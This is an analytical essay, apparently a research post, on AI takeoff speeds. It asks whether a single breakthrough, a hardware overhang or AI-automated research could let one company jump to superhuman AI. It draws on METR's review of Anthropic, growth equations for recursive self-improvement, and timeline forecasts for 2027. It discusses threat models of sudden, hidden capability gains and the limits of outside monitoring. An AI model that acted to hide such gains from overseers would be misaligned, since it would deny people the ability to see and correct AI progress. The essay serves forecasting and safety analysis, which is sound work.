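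Ordinary office work shows a similar gap. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None of them, including the two that lead Epoch's index, met the standard Epoch expects of an employee. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) compares horizons extrapolated from benchmarks with figures OpenAI and Google published about their own internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons are 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's.

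This is evidence that AI is further from transhuman level than the best-known charts suggest, but it is weak evidence about how the remaining gap will close. The number of useful research ideas that models produce could stay at zero for years while the models steadily improve, then rise quickly once their ideas are good enough to be worth testing. Nobody can tell steady progress from none until someone measures the quality of the failed ideas.

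### What public tests miss

METR's public chart plots each model at its release date, so a model finished in January and released in July appears six months after the company had it. If every company always waited six months, the public curve would have the right shape but run six months late. But a company that makes a sudden advance has good reasons to wait longer than usual, or to release a weaker version first. Either would make the company's jump look like a smooth rise on the public chart.

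The public record also has gaps. METR says not to treat its list as a complete record of the most capable models. In May 2026 it had not published horizons for Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 or GPT-5.5, though all three were already public. An evaluation usually takes at least one or two weeks, and publishing the result can take much longer.

Sarma and colleagues recommend that developers track, in a standard form, how much of their research is done by AI, because outsiders' estimates from indirect signs will be far less reliable. They also want monitoring frequent enough to detect a discontinuity while there is still time to act, since an annual assessment could catch it too late.

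Even an outsider with access may not be able to show the public what it has seen. In the study of Anthropic, METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to withhold confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

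## Could one new idea be enough to reach transhuman level?

No single advance in AI so far has been nearly large enough to lift a system to transhuman level. People who still expect one to do so mostly point to the evolution of brains, which seems to have included a leap of that kind at least once. Many of them also expect AI to speed up its own development, but this argument doesn't depend on that.

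### From chimpanzees to humans

The ancestors of humans and chimpanzees separated only about six or seven million years ago. A human brain is roughly three times the size of a chimpanzee's and has much the same parts. Yet humans have built cities and walked on the Moon, and chimpanzees have done nothing close to either. Yudkowsky emphasized this contrast in 2008, when he and Hanson debated the future of AI in a series of blog posts. If modest changes to a brain can make that much difference, modest changes to an AI might too.

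The contrast between humans and other apes shows a jump in what intelligence made possible, but AI Impacts points out that this need not mean a jump in intelligence itself. Early humans may have been only a little cleverer than other apes, but just clever enough to teach their children most of what they had learned. Knowledge could then have built up over thousands of generations, and this build-up could explain much of today's gap between humans and other apes.

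Christiano gives a different reply, arguing that chimpanzees are bad at technology because natural selection hardly ever favoured the ones that were good at it. Simple changes that would have made them better inventors or teachers therefore went unused. Humans are also better at the things that matter to a chimpanzee's survival, but not by nearly as much. AI developers, by contrast, are already searching for general ability and paying heavily for it, so they shouldn't miss such easy gains.

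Whether one new idea could be enough depends on how good developers are at noticing easy gains. A commenter under *Are there simple changes to chimps (or other animals) that would make them much better at accumulating culture?* suggests that AI could jump in ability because researchers have blind spots and may take a long time to notice a big breakthrough. The field has had at least one such blind spot. In 2020 OpenAI researchers published a rule for dividing a computing budget between a larger model and more training text. The rule put too much into size, and DeepMind researchers corrected it in 2022. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) estimates that at the scale of 2023 the correction was worth as much as having 3.7 times the computing power. Developers' computing budgets were growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, so the simple improvement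 that the field had missed for two years was worth less than one year's growth in those budgets.

The chimpanzee argument could even be right without supporting the breakthrough claim. Suppose the human advantage comes mainly from a brain three times as large. Under the corrected rule, a model three times as large also needs three times as much training text, and so nine times the computing power:

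time for budgets to grow ninefold = log 9 ÷ log 4.1 = 1.6 years

A step as important as the one from chimpanzee to human might then take about 19 months of ordinary growth in spending. That is fast, but it would require no new idea, and several companies would probably take the step at around the same time.

### Architecture or content?

Hanson expected AI to develop much as farming and industry did, with many people's inventions building on one another over decades, according to Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. His disagreement with Yudkowsky came from different views of what makes a mind capable. Yudkowsky thought it was mostly architecture, the basic design by which a mind learns and reasons, while Hanson thought it was mostly content, a huge stock of facts, skills and tricks that are each useful for only a few things. Hanson cited the AI researcher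 Douglas Lenat, who had concluded from his early programs that AI systems learn slowly mainly because they know so little.

The answer affects who could get ahead. One team could invent an architecture and keep it secret. Content takes a great many people to produce, and they can sell it or copy it from each other, so it's hard for anyone to build a large lead in it.

Language models have proved both of them partly right. One architecture, the transformer, learns law, chemistry and programming with little special design for each, which is closer to what Yudkowsky expected. But it learns them from an enormous amount of human writing. In *The sample efficiency black hole*, Patel (2026) doubts that developers have made much progress at getting models to learn from less data, and describes "an unimaginably massive black hole of data" at the centre of the models' abilities. Dwarkesh Podcast's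 *Pretraining progress is mostly data* compares improvements in model design between GPT-2 and OLMo-2, an open model, with improvements in training text from 2019 to 2025. On the simplest reading of the results, better text explains most of the progress up to 2024, though the article calls that reading naive.

Hanson seems to have been right that content is important, but the need for it hasn't held developers back as much as he expected, because a single company could collect most of it free from the internet. Its rivals could do the same, which is one reason no company's lead has lasted long.

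### A simple algorithm that nobody has found

Some researchers think language models are the wrong kind of AI because they depend so heavily on human writing. Byrnes (2025), in *Foom & Doom 1*, expects superintelligence to come from a different kind, which works similarly to the brain. ("Foom" is slang for AI suddenly going from unimpressive to superintelligent.) He believes there is a "simple(ish) core of intelligence" that language models lack, and that developers are making up for it with vast amounts of computing power and labour.

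Byrnes's evidence is the human cortex, the brain's outer layer. It has about 100 million repeating units, each with around six layers of cells, and he regards it as one general learning algorithm. The instructions for building a brain have to fit in the human genome, which is rather small. People invented farming, computers and rockets with the same brain design that evolved on the African savannah. They can also start a company and run it for years without supervision, which he thinks no language model will ever do.

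The cortex proves that a compact algorithm for general intelligence exists, but not that developers lack it. A commenter on the original post quotes Beren Millidge, who has worked in both neuroscience and AI, as saying that machine learning has already "cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". The commenter adds that several newer architectures match the transformer but don't substantially beat it, so they may share a bottleneck that only more computing power relieves.

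Given the money at stake, it is surprising that nobody has found a much better algorithm, if one exists. Byrnes admits that such oversights are rare, but gives a few examples, including Bitcoin and wheels on suitcases. He also compares the missing algorithm to a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers that was still unproved in 2025, even though a proof would have earned its finder a million dollars and lasting fame.

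Understanding AI reported in *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026) that Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis in November 2026, found with the company's language model, Claude. Byrnes was right that an answer could stay hidden for a very long time. But he expected language models to play only a minor part in finding the next kind of AI, as search engines and programming tools do now. If they can help prove the Riemann hypothesis, they can probably help find the next kind of AI too, and the companies that own the best models would have an advantage over an unknown team.

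Byrnes's estimates are far more extreme than most people's. He guesses that one gaming graphics card would be enough to train a human-level system from scratch and then run it at human speed. That is a thousandth of the computing power that went into GPT-4. Once the new kind of AI does anything impressive, he expects it to need no more than 30 person-years of further research to become superintelligent, whereas the scenario *AI 2027* allows millions. He expects this to take two years at most, and he can imagine it happening within a single training run.

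Byrnes expects this last stretch to be short because the hard part comes earlier. A language model gets human knowledge quickly by imitating text. The system he has in mind would have to work things out for itself, as the game-playing program AlphaZero did, so it would look useless for a long time. He thinks any obstacle serious enough to stop it above human level would already have stopped it well below that level.

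A commenter on the post, evidently ryan_greenblatt, disputes this. The commenter argues that language models also have a simple core, most of which a 30-page guide could explain, but still took many years of work to reach their present level. Byrnes answers in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) that the core has improved surprisingly little. Apart from the transformer, he credits better learning algorithms with making training perhaps ten times more efficient since 2018, or about 30% a year. He attributes the rest of the progress to things his brain-like AI wouldn't need, such as better training text.

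As a check, Byrnes uses nanochat, a small model that matches GPT-2 on a set of knowledge and reasoning tests. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 to train in 2019, while nanochat costs $73, about 600 times less. Byrnes suggests that hardware became 6 times cheaper, learning algorithms became 5 times better, fitting the software to the hardware gave another factor of 2.5, and better training text gave a factor of 8. These figures are guesses that he chose so that they would multiply to 600. He also says that he is far from an expert on training language models and that the analogy with a future kind of AI is weak.

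### Byrnes's case after the progress of 2026

Since Byrnes wrote his original post, language models have made discoveries of their own. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth, whom Willison quotes, learned that Claude Opus 4.6 had solved a problem he had been working on for several weeks. Later that year, language models disproved the unit distance conjecture, about how many pairs of points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart, and the Jacobian conjecture in algebra, both much better known than Knuth's problem.

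These results haven't changed Byrnes's mind. He argues in *LLMs are still mostly powered by imitative learning not RL* (2026) that mathematicians can follow the unit distance result with concepts they already have. By contrast, in 72 hours AlphaZero built up knowledge of chess and Go that went beyond everything people had learned in centuries. He concedes that the Jacobian result still puzzles mathematicians, because nobody has published the reasoning behind it.

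He thinks language models get most of their ability from imitating text, and much less from reinforcement learning, in which a model practises on problems and a program rewards correct answers. He illustrates this with made-up numbers. Suppose a model that produces random text has a 1 in 10^100 chance of solving a problem. Imitation raises the chance to 1 in 1,000, and reinforcement learning raises it to 90%:

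gain from imitation = log₂(10^97) = 322 doublings

gain from reinforcement learning = log₂(900) = about 10 doublings

By this count, nearly all of the improvement came from imitation. But raising a model's success rate from one in a thousand to nine in ten turns something of little use to most people into something very valuable. Byrnes accepts this, but it suggests a kind of breakthrough he doesn't expect, in which a fairly small addition to a language model supplies the last few doublings for research or planning. The developer would keep everything its model had already learned and would never need a brain-like system that started from nothing.

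It's hard to say what would prove Byrnes wrong. He is confident that language models won't produce technology centuries ahead of ours, but he finds it tricky to turn the limit he has in mind into predictions about what they will be able to do. His example of building a billion-dollar company without human help is a fair test. Language models are probably a long way from passing it, since even the best fell short of an employee's standard in Hong's tests of ordinary office work. But each new result in mathematics makes it less likely that they lack something basic.

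### Would a weaker version come first?

Christiano's most general objection, which also underlies his economic test of takeoff, is that a slightly worse version usually comes first and has large effects of its own. In a comment on Byrnes's case, ryan_greenblatt expects the first version of a brain-like algorithm to be inefficient, perhaps needing a thousand times as much computing power as a brain. Developers would combine it with language models and run it on their largest clusters. Such a system would be doing a large part of AI research more than a year before anyone could train a superintelligence on a gaming card.

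Yudkowsky accepted in the 2021 debate that there would be precursors, but said they might change almost nothing until one crossed a threshold. The website for his later book with Nate Soares repeats the argument. According to its page *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, any of a dozen factors could be the missing piece that separates one company's AI from the others.

Yudkowsky's analogy of the nuclear pile shows how a threshold like this works. Suppose each splitting atom causes k others to split, on average:

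total number of atoms split, for each one that starts a chain = 1 ÷ (1 − k)

If k is 0.9, the total is 10, and if k is 0.99, it is 100. At 1 the formula has no finite answer, and the reaction sustains itself. A pile at 0.9 is therefore a true precursor that produces almost no power. But its builders would not be taken by surprise, because they could measure the reaction as they added material and calculate where the threshold lay. Precursors of transhuman AI could similarly have little economic value, while anyone with access to them could learn a great deal from them.

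Much depends on how quickly a new kind of AI would go from useful to transhuman. In one training run, AlphaGo Zero, a forerunner of AlphaZero, went from about the level of the thousandth-best human player at hour 15 to above the best at hour 40. By then it had used less than three times as much computing power as at hour 15, but progress within a single run can look misleadingly fast. Allowing for this, ryan_greenblatt estimates in a comment that going from a skilled player to a strongly superhuman one takes 30 to 300 times as much computing power. If developers were already using all their chips, and their computing budgets grew by a factor of 4.1 a year, that increase would take between 2.4 and 4 years. If they had 300 times as many chips as the new algorithm first needed, they could make the increase at once.

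### What a hardware overhang would change

This second case is a hardware overhang. A commenter on Byrnes's post estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10^23 computing operations in a lifetime, which would have cost roughly $200,000 in 2025. GPT-4's training took about 2 × 10^25 operations, or 67 lifetimes' worth. If that training ran for 100 days, the same chips could perform one lifetime's worth in a day and a half, provided the algorithm could spread its work over all of them. On Byrnes's lower estimate, they would need less than three hours.

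A developer that found such an algorithm could make the model much larger, retrain it within days, and run many copies. Byrnes expects the world to have enough chips by then to run hundreds of millions of systems that think at human speed. The developer wouldn't need revenue from customers to buy more hardware. Byrnes doubts that the developer would release anything before reaching superintelligence, or even use the system much internally, because the engineers would gain more by improving it.

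That would support the single-system claim, but one developer would find it hard to keep exclusive control of an algorithm that runs on cheap hardware. Byrnes himself estimates that tens of thousands of people and organisations could train a superintelligence once they knew the method. So an overhang makes the jump larger but the first developer's monopoly less secure. It also makes precursors more likely, because developers with plenty of spare chips can get useful work out of an inefficient first version.

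Nobody knows how large the overhang would be. *Contra Yudkowsky on doom from foom 2* takes the view that brains are already reasonably efficient, which drew objections because it would seem to rule out the leap from chimpanzees to humans as well. But one commenter who worried about rapid progress still expected better software to give only a 10- to 1,000-fold gain before developers needed new hardware. The commenter thought a gain of about 100-fold might take six to twelve months, whereas some stories have AI improving more than 10,000-fold within days.

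### Where past gains came from

AI Impacts reviewed the main arguments for a large discontinuity in AI progress, and none persuaded it to raise its estimate above the base rate for all technologies. Measuring how much individual ideas have already improved AI is a more direct way to judge what one idea can do.

Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* that better algorithms made training language models about 22,000 times more efficient between 2012 and 2023, so a developer in 2023 could match an older model's performance with a tiny fraction of the computing power. They based this figure on the published results of hundreds of models, and it doesn't show which ideas were responsible.

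Gundlach and colleagues trained small models with and without certain improvements and compared how much computing power each needed to reach the same performance. Most improvements saved very little computing power. Together, all the improvements they tested, including the transformer, made a small model only 7.9 times more efficient than an LSTM, the kind of network developers used before transformers. Multiplying the separate gains would have given 21.7, so the improvements partly overlap.

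The transformer's advantage grew with scale, however. An LSTM needed 7.9 times as much computing power to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. At the budgets typical of 2017, Gundlach and colleagues put the factor at about 77. They then extended the trend to the much larger budgets of 2023:

| Change | Gain in efficiency at 2023 scale | Doublings | Share of the total |
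|---|---|---|---|
| From LSTMs to transformers | 352 times | 8.5 | 72% |
| Better balance between model size and training text | 3.7 times | 1.9 | 16% |
| Everything else in the study | 2.6 times | 1.4 | 12% |
| All together | about 3,360 times | 11.7 | 100% |

Two ideas account for 88% of the gain, and one of them for most of it. Progress in algorithms therefore looks much more like a few breakthroughs than the smooth record of AI's abilities would suggest. The figures are rough, because the largest transformer in the experiments had only 29 million parameters, and small errors in the trend matter a lot when it is extended to much larger models. The total is also smaller than the earlier estimate by a factor of 6.5. Some of the difference could come from better training text, which Gundlach and colleagues didn't test. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that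 improvements in data may even explain most of what researchers have called algorithmic progress. The study by Gundlach and colleagues also stops in 2023, before developers began to train models to reason.

Even the transformer was a modest leap compared with the breakthrough the claim requires. With budgets growing by a factor of 4.1 a year, its 77-fold gain equals about three years of extra spending. Developers also didn't get the whole gain at once, because the transformer's advantage over an LSTM grows with computing power. As developers use more computing power, a transformer-based model becomes about 63% more efficient each year relative to an LSTM, even without new ideas, but no more efficient relative to a plain transformer.

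This pattern makes it harder for a small team to succeed suddenly. On those figures, each tenfold increase in computing power multiplies the transformer's advantage by about 2.2. If a new method behaved the same way and made a large company's training 500 times more efficient, a team with a ten-thousandth of the company's computing power would gain a factor of only about 20. The team might not even recognise what it had found, because a method that greatly improves large models can look ordinary in small ones, or even make them worse. Byrnes's algorithm would be an exception if it needed as little computing power as he thinks, but the transformer, the most important idea in the history of language models, helps most when computing power is plentiful.

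A large company has neither problem, since it can test a promising method at full scale and then use it there immediately. Astral Codex Ten's *New Paradigms Won't Save You* makes this point about timing. Five years passed between the transformer and ChatGPT, mostly because developers had to scale up, and they have now done that. The article also offers a rule of thumb for when to expect another idea as important as the transformer, which is nine years old:

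chance of another within t years = t ÷ (t + 9)

That gives a 25% chance within three years and a 50% chance within nine. The rule uses only the age of the last big idea, so it ignores that many more people are now looking for one. According to the article, a new idea is unlikely to cause a jump, because companies will have little reason to adopt a new method until the old one stops improving with scale, and progress will then continue at about the same rate.

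But a company might adopt a better method before it had to. If the method were as good as the transformer was at 2023 scale, the company would immediately gain the equivalent of 352 times as much computing power, or just over four years of growth in computing budgets. The jump would be smaller than the one from the first ChatGPT in late 2022 to the systems of late 2026, which also benefited from better data and training methods. But it could be enough to reach transhuman level if the company was already close.

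## Could AI doing AI research produce a jump inside one company?

A company could move far ahead of the previous trend in AI progress without any breakthrough if AI did much of its research. The improvements might each be ordinary, but the company would find them faster and faster, and outsiders would see only the systems it chose to release.

Suppose a company releases a new system every six months, and each release normally adds six months of progress. If AI makes the company's progress ten times as fast, the next release will add five years of progress at the old rate. Outsiders would measure a jump of four and a half years above the old trend, while the company's engineers would have seen steady improvement between releases.

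years gained on the old trend = (new pace ÷ old pace − 1) × years at the new pace

A ten-year jump would take a company ten years at twice the old pace, but only 13 months at ten times the old pace.

### Yudkowsky's 1998 model

In *Singularity Analysis*, Yudkowsky described a self-improving program in terms of its computing power, its intelligence, and its efficiency, which is how much intelligence it gets from that power. A more intelligent program can rewrite its own code to be more efficient, which makes it more intelligent again. Its computing power stays roughly fixed in the short run, until it is intelligent enough to design better hardware.

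The outcome depends on how large a further gain each gain produces. The program keeps improving if each gain leads to another at least as large, but soon stalls if the next is only half as large. Yudkowsky, who later used a nuclear pile as an analogy for this process, called the point where sustained improvement begins the "Transcend Point".

Yudkowsky expected the program to stall while it could tune its parts but didn't understand its overall design. Lenat's program EURISKO, which improved some of its own rules, had stalled in a similar way because it couldn't program itself to work in new areas. Yudkowsky predicted that once a program understood its own architecture, its intelligence would "snap" upwards, starting below human level and quickly passing it.

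Computing power would then determine how far the program went. If the first version needed a hundred times the computing power of a human brain, matching the brain's efficiency would free 99% of that power for further growth. This is an early description of a hardware overhang. If the program ran on a tenth of a brain's computing power, it would have no spare computing power and might stay near human level while computers doubled in power two or three times. Yudkowsky guessed that such a pause would last ten years at most.

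Yudkowsky took seriously More's suggestion that AI might get stuck at human level. People all have roughly the same intelligence, so there could be a universal barrier at that level. Yudkowsky replied that people can't rewrite their own brains, so the human level is little evidence of where a program that can rewrite itself would stall. The essay has no data to support its argument, and he admitted that More could be right.

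### When does the loop speed up?

Economists have a standard equation for this kind of process, based on Charles Jones's 1995 theory of innovation. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI. Let A be the efficiency of a company's software. If A doubles, the company needs half as much computing power to train a model of the same ability. Let L be research effort. Then

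growth rate of A = k × L^λ × A^(−β)

The number k only sets the scale. λ measures how much extra research effort helps, and is below 1 if researchers get in each other's way or repeat each other's work. β measures how much harder improvements become as the easy ones run out.

When people do the research, L grows only as fast as the company hires. When AI does it, better software gives the company more or better researchers on the same chips, so L rises with A:

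growth rate of A = k × A^(λ − β)

Growth speeds up if λ is larger than β, or in other words if r = λ ÷ β is above 1. Roughly, r is the number of times efficiency doubles each time research effort doubles. If β is 1, each doubling of efficiency takes 2^(1 − r) times as long as the one before:

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the last | Time for ten doublings | Time for all doublings |
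|---|---|---|---|
| 1.2 | 0.87 | 5.8 times the first | 7.7 times the first |
| 1 | 1 | 10 times the first | No limit |
| 0.7 | 1.23 | 30 times the first | No limit |

The starting speed matters as much as r. If efficiency triples every year, it doubles every 7.6 months, and ten doublings, a thousandfold gain, take 6.3 years. Suppose automation suddenly shortens the next doubling to one month. Ten doublings would then take about six months if r is 1.2 and two and a half years if r is 0.7. So a company can get years ahead of its old trend even if each doubling takes longer than the last.

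If r stays above 1, the equation gives infinite efficiency within a finite time, which is impossible because every program needs some computation. In the example with r at 1.2, the 26th doubling would take less than a day. Improvements must become harder to find at some point, pushing r below 1, so the size of the jump depends on how many doublings a company achieves before then.

### How large is r?

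A simple way to estimate r is to divide the past growth rate of efficiency by the past growth rate of research effort. Cunningham and colleagues assume that both have roughly tripled each year:

r = log 3 ÷ log 3 = 1

That is exactly on the boundary between speeding up and slowing down, but it is very uncertain. Estimates of the yearly gain in efficiency range from 1.5-fold for small models to 10-fold for everything that goes into a large one. If research effort has tripled each year, those figures put r between 0.4 and 2.1. The growth of research effort is uncertain too, because outsiders don't know how companies divide their research budgets between people, experiments and running AI.

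In 2025, Tom Davidson and Daniel Eth made Forethought's main case that automated research could set off an accelerating loop. In a second paper that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used a middle value of 1.2 for r, with a range of 0.4 to 3.6. They guessed that the loop had about a 60% chance of producing more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance of producing more than ten years of progress in that time. So in Forethought's own model, a jump of the size AI Impacts calls rare is possible but fairly unlikely.

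These calculations assume that AI has taken over the research completely. To judge the loop as it is now, Cunningham and colleagues ask how much more research a company gets done when its AI gains one point on Epoch AI's index. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, is one point above Claude Opus 4.7. They estimate that the index rises about 6.5 points each time efficiency grows 2.7-fold:

strength of the loop = r × gain in research effort per point × 6.5

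With r at 1, the loop sustains itself if each point adds about 15% to research effort, because 0.15 × 6.5 is about 1. Opus 4.8 is 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when AI gave researchers no clear speed-up. In a survey published in April 2026, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point, compounded, which gives the loop a strength of 0.09 × 6.5, or about 0.6.

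Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is probably too high. They also think the return per point is rising, since the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. An average over 16 points can obscure this rise. If the whole fourfold gain had come in the last five points, each of those points would have added more than 30%, twice the threshold.

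Better AI also brings in revenue or investment, which a company can spend on more chips to strengthen the loop. If the software loop has a strength of 0.6, these financial loops would have to supply another 0.4 to keep progress accelerating. The company would then need customers, or at least investors who expected it to have some. If the software loop's strength were above 1, progress could keep accelerating on the chips the company already had.

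### What could stall the loop?

AI will probably speed up some parts of AI research much more than others. Cunningham and colleagues show how this could cause a "growth spurt" that soon stalls. Suppose training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. Making that process 100 times more efficient cuts the computing power needed from 1 unit to 0.505, which almost doubles overall efficiency. Another hundredfold improvement would raise overall efficiency by only about 1%.

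Some parts also have little room for improvement. If the code that runs calculations on chips already achieves 50% of what the chips can do, perfecting it can only double its speed. AI is likely to help most with tasks like this, where a program can easily check the result. It would help less with designing new architectures, which are expensive to test. A short burst of progress would look just like the start of an intelligence explosion until it slowed, even to the company's staff.

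**Experiments need chips.** Epoch AI estimates that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and the rest into experiments and other training that didn't directly produce a released model. A company can copy its AI researchers much more easily than its chips. If labour and experimental computing power are equally important, and one can partly make up for the other, a common assumption is

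pace of algorithmic progress = √(research labour × experimental computing power)

Ten times as much labour on the same chips then makes progress 3.2 times as fast. But if every idea needs a fixed amount of testing, extra labour doesn't speed up progress once the chips are fully used. In a 2025 study, Parker Whitfill and Cheryl Wu tried to estimate from companies' spending how well labour can replace experiments, but the results were inconclusive.

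AI systems that do research also use chips that could have run experiments. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power spent on running AI for internal coding had grown 100-fold in six months. But better judgement can reduce the number of experiments needed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a comparison of AI research decisions in which Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for Claude models from 2025.

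Larger training runs may also be necessary. Gundlach and colleagues found that the transformer's advantage grew with computing power. If most good ideas are like that, a company with a fixed number of chips could discover methods that it has too little computing power to benefit from. But researchers may have found so many such methods only because their computing budgets were growing. With a fixed budget, they would have had more reason to look for methods that help at the scale they already had.

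A researcher often can't form the next question until the last result is in, so extra copies of an AI researcher help less than their number suggests. In the growth equation, this means λ is well below 1. If λ is 0.5, a hundred times as many researchers make progress only ten times as fast. Making each AI think faster would help more than making more copies.

Training takes time too. If a new model needs nine months of research and then three months of training, research at ten times the speed shortens the cycle from twelve months to just under four. The company could use its gains in efficiency to shorten the training as well, but the model would then lose some of the extra ability those gains could have given it.

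None of these limits rules out a jump, but together they make it likely that the loop would speed up for a while and then hit the tightest one, much as Yudkowsky expected in 1998. But they imply a different estimate from his of how far the program would get first.

### Twice as fast at Anthropic

The best measurement of the loop so far is METR's estimate that the pace of model improvement at Anthropic has about doubled. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR spent eleven weeks at the company with the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff, held about fifteen interviews, and studied internal data on test scores, training, headcount and AI use.

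Scores on Anthropic's version of Epoch's index had been rising 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways to analyse the data gave between 1.1 and 2.9. When METR included models from every developer, the figure fell to 1.4, possibly because tests had underrated Anthropic's earlier models and so made its later progress look too fast.

METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current speed-up. It was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the cause, but thought factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025. Outsiders can't check the 80% estimate without the evidence Anthropic withheld, and METR says much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations.

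According to Bot Mutiny, METR found that AI couldn't yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the central parts of model training, though researchers saw "signs of life". The doubling therefore came from AI helping people it couldn't yet replace.

Anthropic's record also shows that steady progress inside a company can look like a jump from outside. Mowshowitz notes that someone who looked only at public models could see one jump at Claude Mythos and otherwise no change in the rate of progress. When the unreleased models are included, that jump becomes part of a steeper trend.

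Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI", meaning roughly double the fastest pace the company sustained before AI helped much. Anthropic told prospective shareholders in early November that it "may imminently meet" this threshold. Cotra reads METR's findings as showing that Anthropic had already met it. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models the company had on 15 July were already past their early warning threshold, though it agreed that the risk of catastrophe from them was low.

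### How much faster are the researchers?

If AI doubles a company's overall rate of progress, it must speed up the researchers by much more than that. AI improves partly from better algorithms and partly from more training compute, and METR says training compute did not grow faster than before. Cotra calculates that if algorithms normally supply between half and two thirds of progress, they must have improved 2.5 to 3 times as fast as usual to double the total.

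Algorithmic progress depends on computing power for experiments as well as on labour. If the two matter equally, and only labour has grown faster than usual, the speed-up in labour must be the square of the speed-up in algorithms. Cotra allows for some uncertainty by assuming that algorithms improve 2 to 3 times faster, which implies a labour speed-up of 4 to 9 times. She raises this to perhaps 10 times because the company has also been using up easy improvements faster. She pictures each researcher having ten days for every day that passes outside. Hiring can't easily match this, since ten people rarely get ten times as much done as one.

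Anthropic's staff reported a speed-up of about 12 times in October 2026, which seems to fit, but the figure comes from informal polls on the company's chat system, and METR treats it as very loose evidence. In May, METR (2026) had criticised Anthropic for relying on a staff survey, because of its small sample, its wording, and the difficulty people have in estimating their own speed-up. Technical workers in a separate METR survey reported gains of only 1.4 to 2 times.

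Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Kwa, a researcher at METR, argues that if coding took half of an engineer's time, and every project still needed the same amount of other work, infinitely fast coding could only double the number of projects, and so the amount of code. An eightfold rise means that either the other work got faster too or each useful result now involves more code. One commenter on Kwa's post leans towards the second explanation, because teams can test many more ideas when code is quick to write but may find good ones about as often as before.

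### The forecast for 2027

METR's study had a large effect on forecasters. The AI Futures Project, the group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, revised its dates five days later. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, combine METR's doubling with its guess that AI caused 80% of the gain, and conclude that AI alone was making Anthropic's progress 1.7 times as fast. A simple calculation gives about the same answer:

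pace due to AI = 1 + 0.8 × (1.9 − 1) = 1.72

They then forecast when a company would have a "superhuman AI researcher". By this they mean AI so good that the company would rather rely on it alone than have the world's best human researchers without AI. Their methods gave these dates:

| Method | Forecast |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent trend in AI's research judgement | July or September 2027 |
| Extend the speed-up that staff report | Mid-2028 |
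| Extend Anthropic's chart of how automated its research tasks are | Late 2027 |
| Extend the rising speed-up from each point on Epoch's index | July or December 2027 |
| Use the runs of their full model that match METR's estimate | February 2027 |

All the forecasters now think this AI will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. Their estimates of the chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 range from 35% to 65%.

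The agreement among the methods is less impressive than it looks, because most of them use data from Anthropic, and several use its staff's estimates. The earliest date, in February, is also weak because it comes from futures that were very unlikely under the full model. That model runs many possible futures with different settings, and the forecasters kept only those in which AI was speeding up progress 1.7-fold by November 2026. Even on the most aggressive forecaster's settings, fewer than 4% of the runs reached that speed-up by then. The date moved later when the forecasters also required a 1.2-fold speed-up in May 2026.

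In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) had reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed and that they felt somewhat more confident in them. The large shift in their forecasts within three months shows how much those forecasts depend on METR's two numbers, the doubling and the 80%.

### Did AI cause the speed-up?

nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a running thread of short posts, offered a different explanation in November 2026. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when it introduced reasoning training. Anthropic's models showed no such change until late 2025, and then their pace also roughly doubled. Each company has sped up once, so Anthropic may simply have got the full benefit of reasoning training later.

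Reasoning training would raise Anthropic's pace once and then leave it at about double, whereas a strong feedback loop should make the pace keep rising. One year of data is too little to tell which explanation is right, although METR, based on evidence nobody else can see, thinks AI is more likely to be the main cause.

Tadepalli (2026), who at first largely endorsed METR's findings, suggests in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic may also have run more experiments. METR ruled out faster growth in computing power for training, but not for experiments. Using a model by ryan_greenblatt, Tadepalli estimates that twice the usual computing power for experiments would make overall progress 1.24 times as fast. A company whose researchers had become more productive would want to give them more chips, so Anthropic quite likely did run more experiments. AI would still deserve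 some of the credit, but the loop would be weaker on a fixed stock of chips than the doubling suggests.

Tadepalli also doubts that researchers are working seven or more times as fast. If research speed rises only with the square root of the number of researchers, a sevenfold speed-up is equivalent to having 49 times as many researchers, so Anthropic should prefer losing 98% of its researchers to losing its AI. When OpenAI asked its own researchers a similar question, the median answer was that they would give up 40% of their team's headcount to keep the best current AI instead of going back to GPT-5.2. By the same rule, that is a speed-up of only 1.3 times (the square root of 1 ÷ 0.6), which would make overall progress about 1.1 times as fast.

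That comparison is somewhat biased against the higher estimates, because GPT-5.2 was already useful for research and OpenAI's question measured only what newer models had added. The answers also describe a different company. Still, people have to think harder to say how many colleagues they would give up than to pick a multiple in a poll, and the gap between 1.3 and 12 is a good reason to distrust the polls.

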